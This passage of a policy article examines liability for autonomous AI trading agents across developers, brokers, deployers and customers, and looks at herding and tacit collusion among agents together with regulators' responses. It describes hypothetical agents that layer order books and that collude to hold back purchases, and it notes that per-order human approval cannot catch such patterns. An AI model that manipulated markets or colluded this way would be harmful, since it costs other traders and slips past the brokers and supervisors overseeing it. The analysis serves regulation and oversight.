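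In their letter, Foster and Sherman asked 13 questions, including what liability AI developers bear, whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether those who provide or control agents would have to act in the customer's best interest. They requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reported finding no public response as of 13 August.

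Existing American law settles part of this. A broker can't use a contract to waive the securities laws, and the Market Access Rule requires it to keep direct control of the risk checks on orders it sends to an exchange. A disclaimer doesn't bind the pension fund that sold at 9.97, because the fund never agreed to it. But disclaimers may affect whether the broker has a duty to act in the customer's best interest, since that duty applies when a broker recommends a trade or strategy. That is presumably why brokers say they don't recommend the agents. This defence is weaker when the broker itself offers a ready-made agent, as Robinhood has done since September.

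The EU's new strict liability rules for defective products cover software, but they pose little risk to developers of trading agents. The rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses like those of the pension fund.

A sensible division of responsibility would start from what each party can see and change. Suppose the same model layers the order book once a day in each of 1,000 customers' accounts, saving the customer 30 each time. A customer sees one cancelled order and a slightly better price, which is no reason for suspicion. The broker can see 1,000 cancellations with the same pattern, and the developer can retrain the model. Each customer should return the 30, but fining them would be absurd.

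| Party | What it can see or change | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests, and how it learns | Dangerous tendencies that it knew about, or should have found, and did not disclose or correct |
| Broker | Orders from all its customers | Missing checks on orders, and patterns that it could have noticed |
| Deployer, meaning whoever configures and runs the agent | Its goal, tools, limits and tests | Poor testing and supervision, and the return of profits the agent made for the deployer |
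| Customer who uses somebody else's agent | The instructions, and whatever the agent reports | Improper instructions, ignored warnings, and the return of profits in the account |

These roles can overlap. The hydrologist who built his own trading system is developer, deployer and customer, though he rents the underlying language model. A trader who lost money shouldn't have to work out which party was at fault before recovering anything. The simplest rule is that whoever received the profit returns it, and can then claim against a broker or developer that caused the problem. Such claims will often fail if the developer's terms limit its liability, which is a reason for regulators to set minimum terms.

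Holding someone responsible for an agent also requires knowing whose agent it is. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that banks may be unable to confirm that customers have authorised the agents acting in their accounts, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The FCA plans a framework for AI systems that act on customers' behalf, covering identity, delegated authority and accountability, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports.

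British regulators want named people inside firms to answer for AI systems, and the FCA says that senior managers should be personally responsible. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that heads of trading would answer for AI strategies that went wrong. Naming someone prevents departments from blaming one another. But the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that a person with little real control can become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for a failure of the whole system. The manager therefore needs the authority and the time to stop the agent.

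Requiring a person to approve every order doesn't provide that control. The layering agent sends two sell orders and a purchase each time, or 600 orders a day. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take five hours, and none would look suspicious on its own. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, and she thinks more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed (*Agents of change*, 2026).

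Legal 500 reports on a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

### Harms that no single agent commits

Markets can also be harmed when no agent has sent a false order. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 5,000 shares, and all sell them after reading the same worrying news. If every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by 0.01, the price falls by 0.50. Each agent's sales account for 0.0005 of that, which is too little to measure. If one agent had kept its shares, the price would still have fallen by 0.4995.

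None of the rules above covers this herding well. Each agent's orders were real offers to sell, so they misled nobody and pass the profit-source test. Each owner may also have tested its agent carefully. Strict liability could make each owner pay for its share of the price fall, but that would in effect tax selling during bad news.

Tacit collusion raises the same difficulty. The two speculators who held back cost sellers 400, but competition law in the EU and the US generally requires an agreement or other coordination, and merely adapting to a rival's behaviour is lawful. A ban would also oblige a speculator to buy more than it wants to, a strange duty to impose on one trader.

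Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference alone. That principle might condemn speculators who know that they are cheating sellers by holding back together. It fits herding badly, because people who sell a falling share are protecting their savings and have no duty to the market to keep holding it.

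Still, the claim that individual responsibility can't cover these harms goes too far. If one company's model runs all 1,000 accounts, that company's single decision affected every sale. It can test many copies together, and it should answer for failing to do so. The same applies to a firm whose agents collude with each other. The claim is much more convincing when the agents come from many developers who happened to train them on similar data, because then only a supervisor or an exchange can see the danger and act on it.

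Central banks became more concerned about this during 2026. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the Bank was preparing tests of herding that could worsen a selloff. In a speech on 11 November, listed as "Principals and Agents" in the Bank's *Speeches*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment examined what could happen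 when many agents respond to similar information.

Breeden went furthest in describing possible remedies. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, together with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of agents' design cause herding. She said this work could explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether authorities need a switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

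Building public goals into agents' objectives would probably require a rule that applies to every firm, because no firm would volunteer to take a larger loss while its competitors sold. In the example, an agent that sells with the rest gets an average of 0.25 a share below the price before the news, and loses 1,250. An agent that waits to steady the market loses 2,500, at least until the price recovers.

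A switch that halts trading is easier to impose, and American exchanges already stop trading in shares when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. But a general halt also stops people who urgently need to sell. Stopping only the faulty agents would require exchanges to know which orders come from which model. A switch also does nothing about collusion, which can continue for months without a sudden fall in prices.

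In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers treats Breeden's speech as a sign that the Bank may want rules specifically for AI, after years of saying that existing ones were enough. Breeden was more cautious, speaking of questions to explore and frameworks that may be needed. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October that his priority was to use his existing powers. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could help with harms that no single agent causes, because a supervisor who receives the same minor report from 50 firms can see a common fault that each firm would mistake for bad luck.
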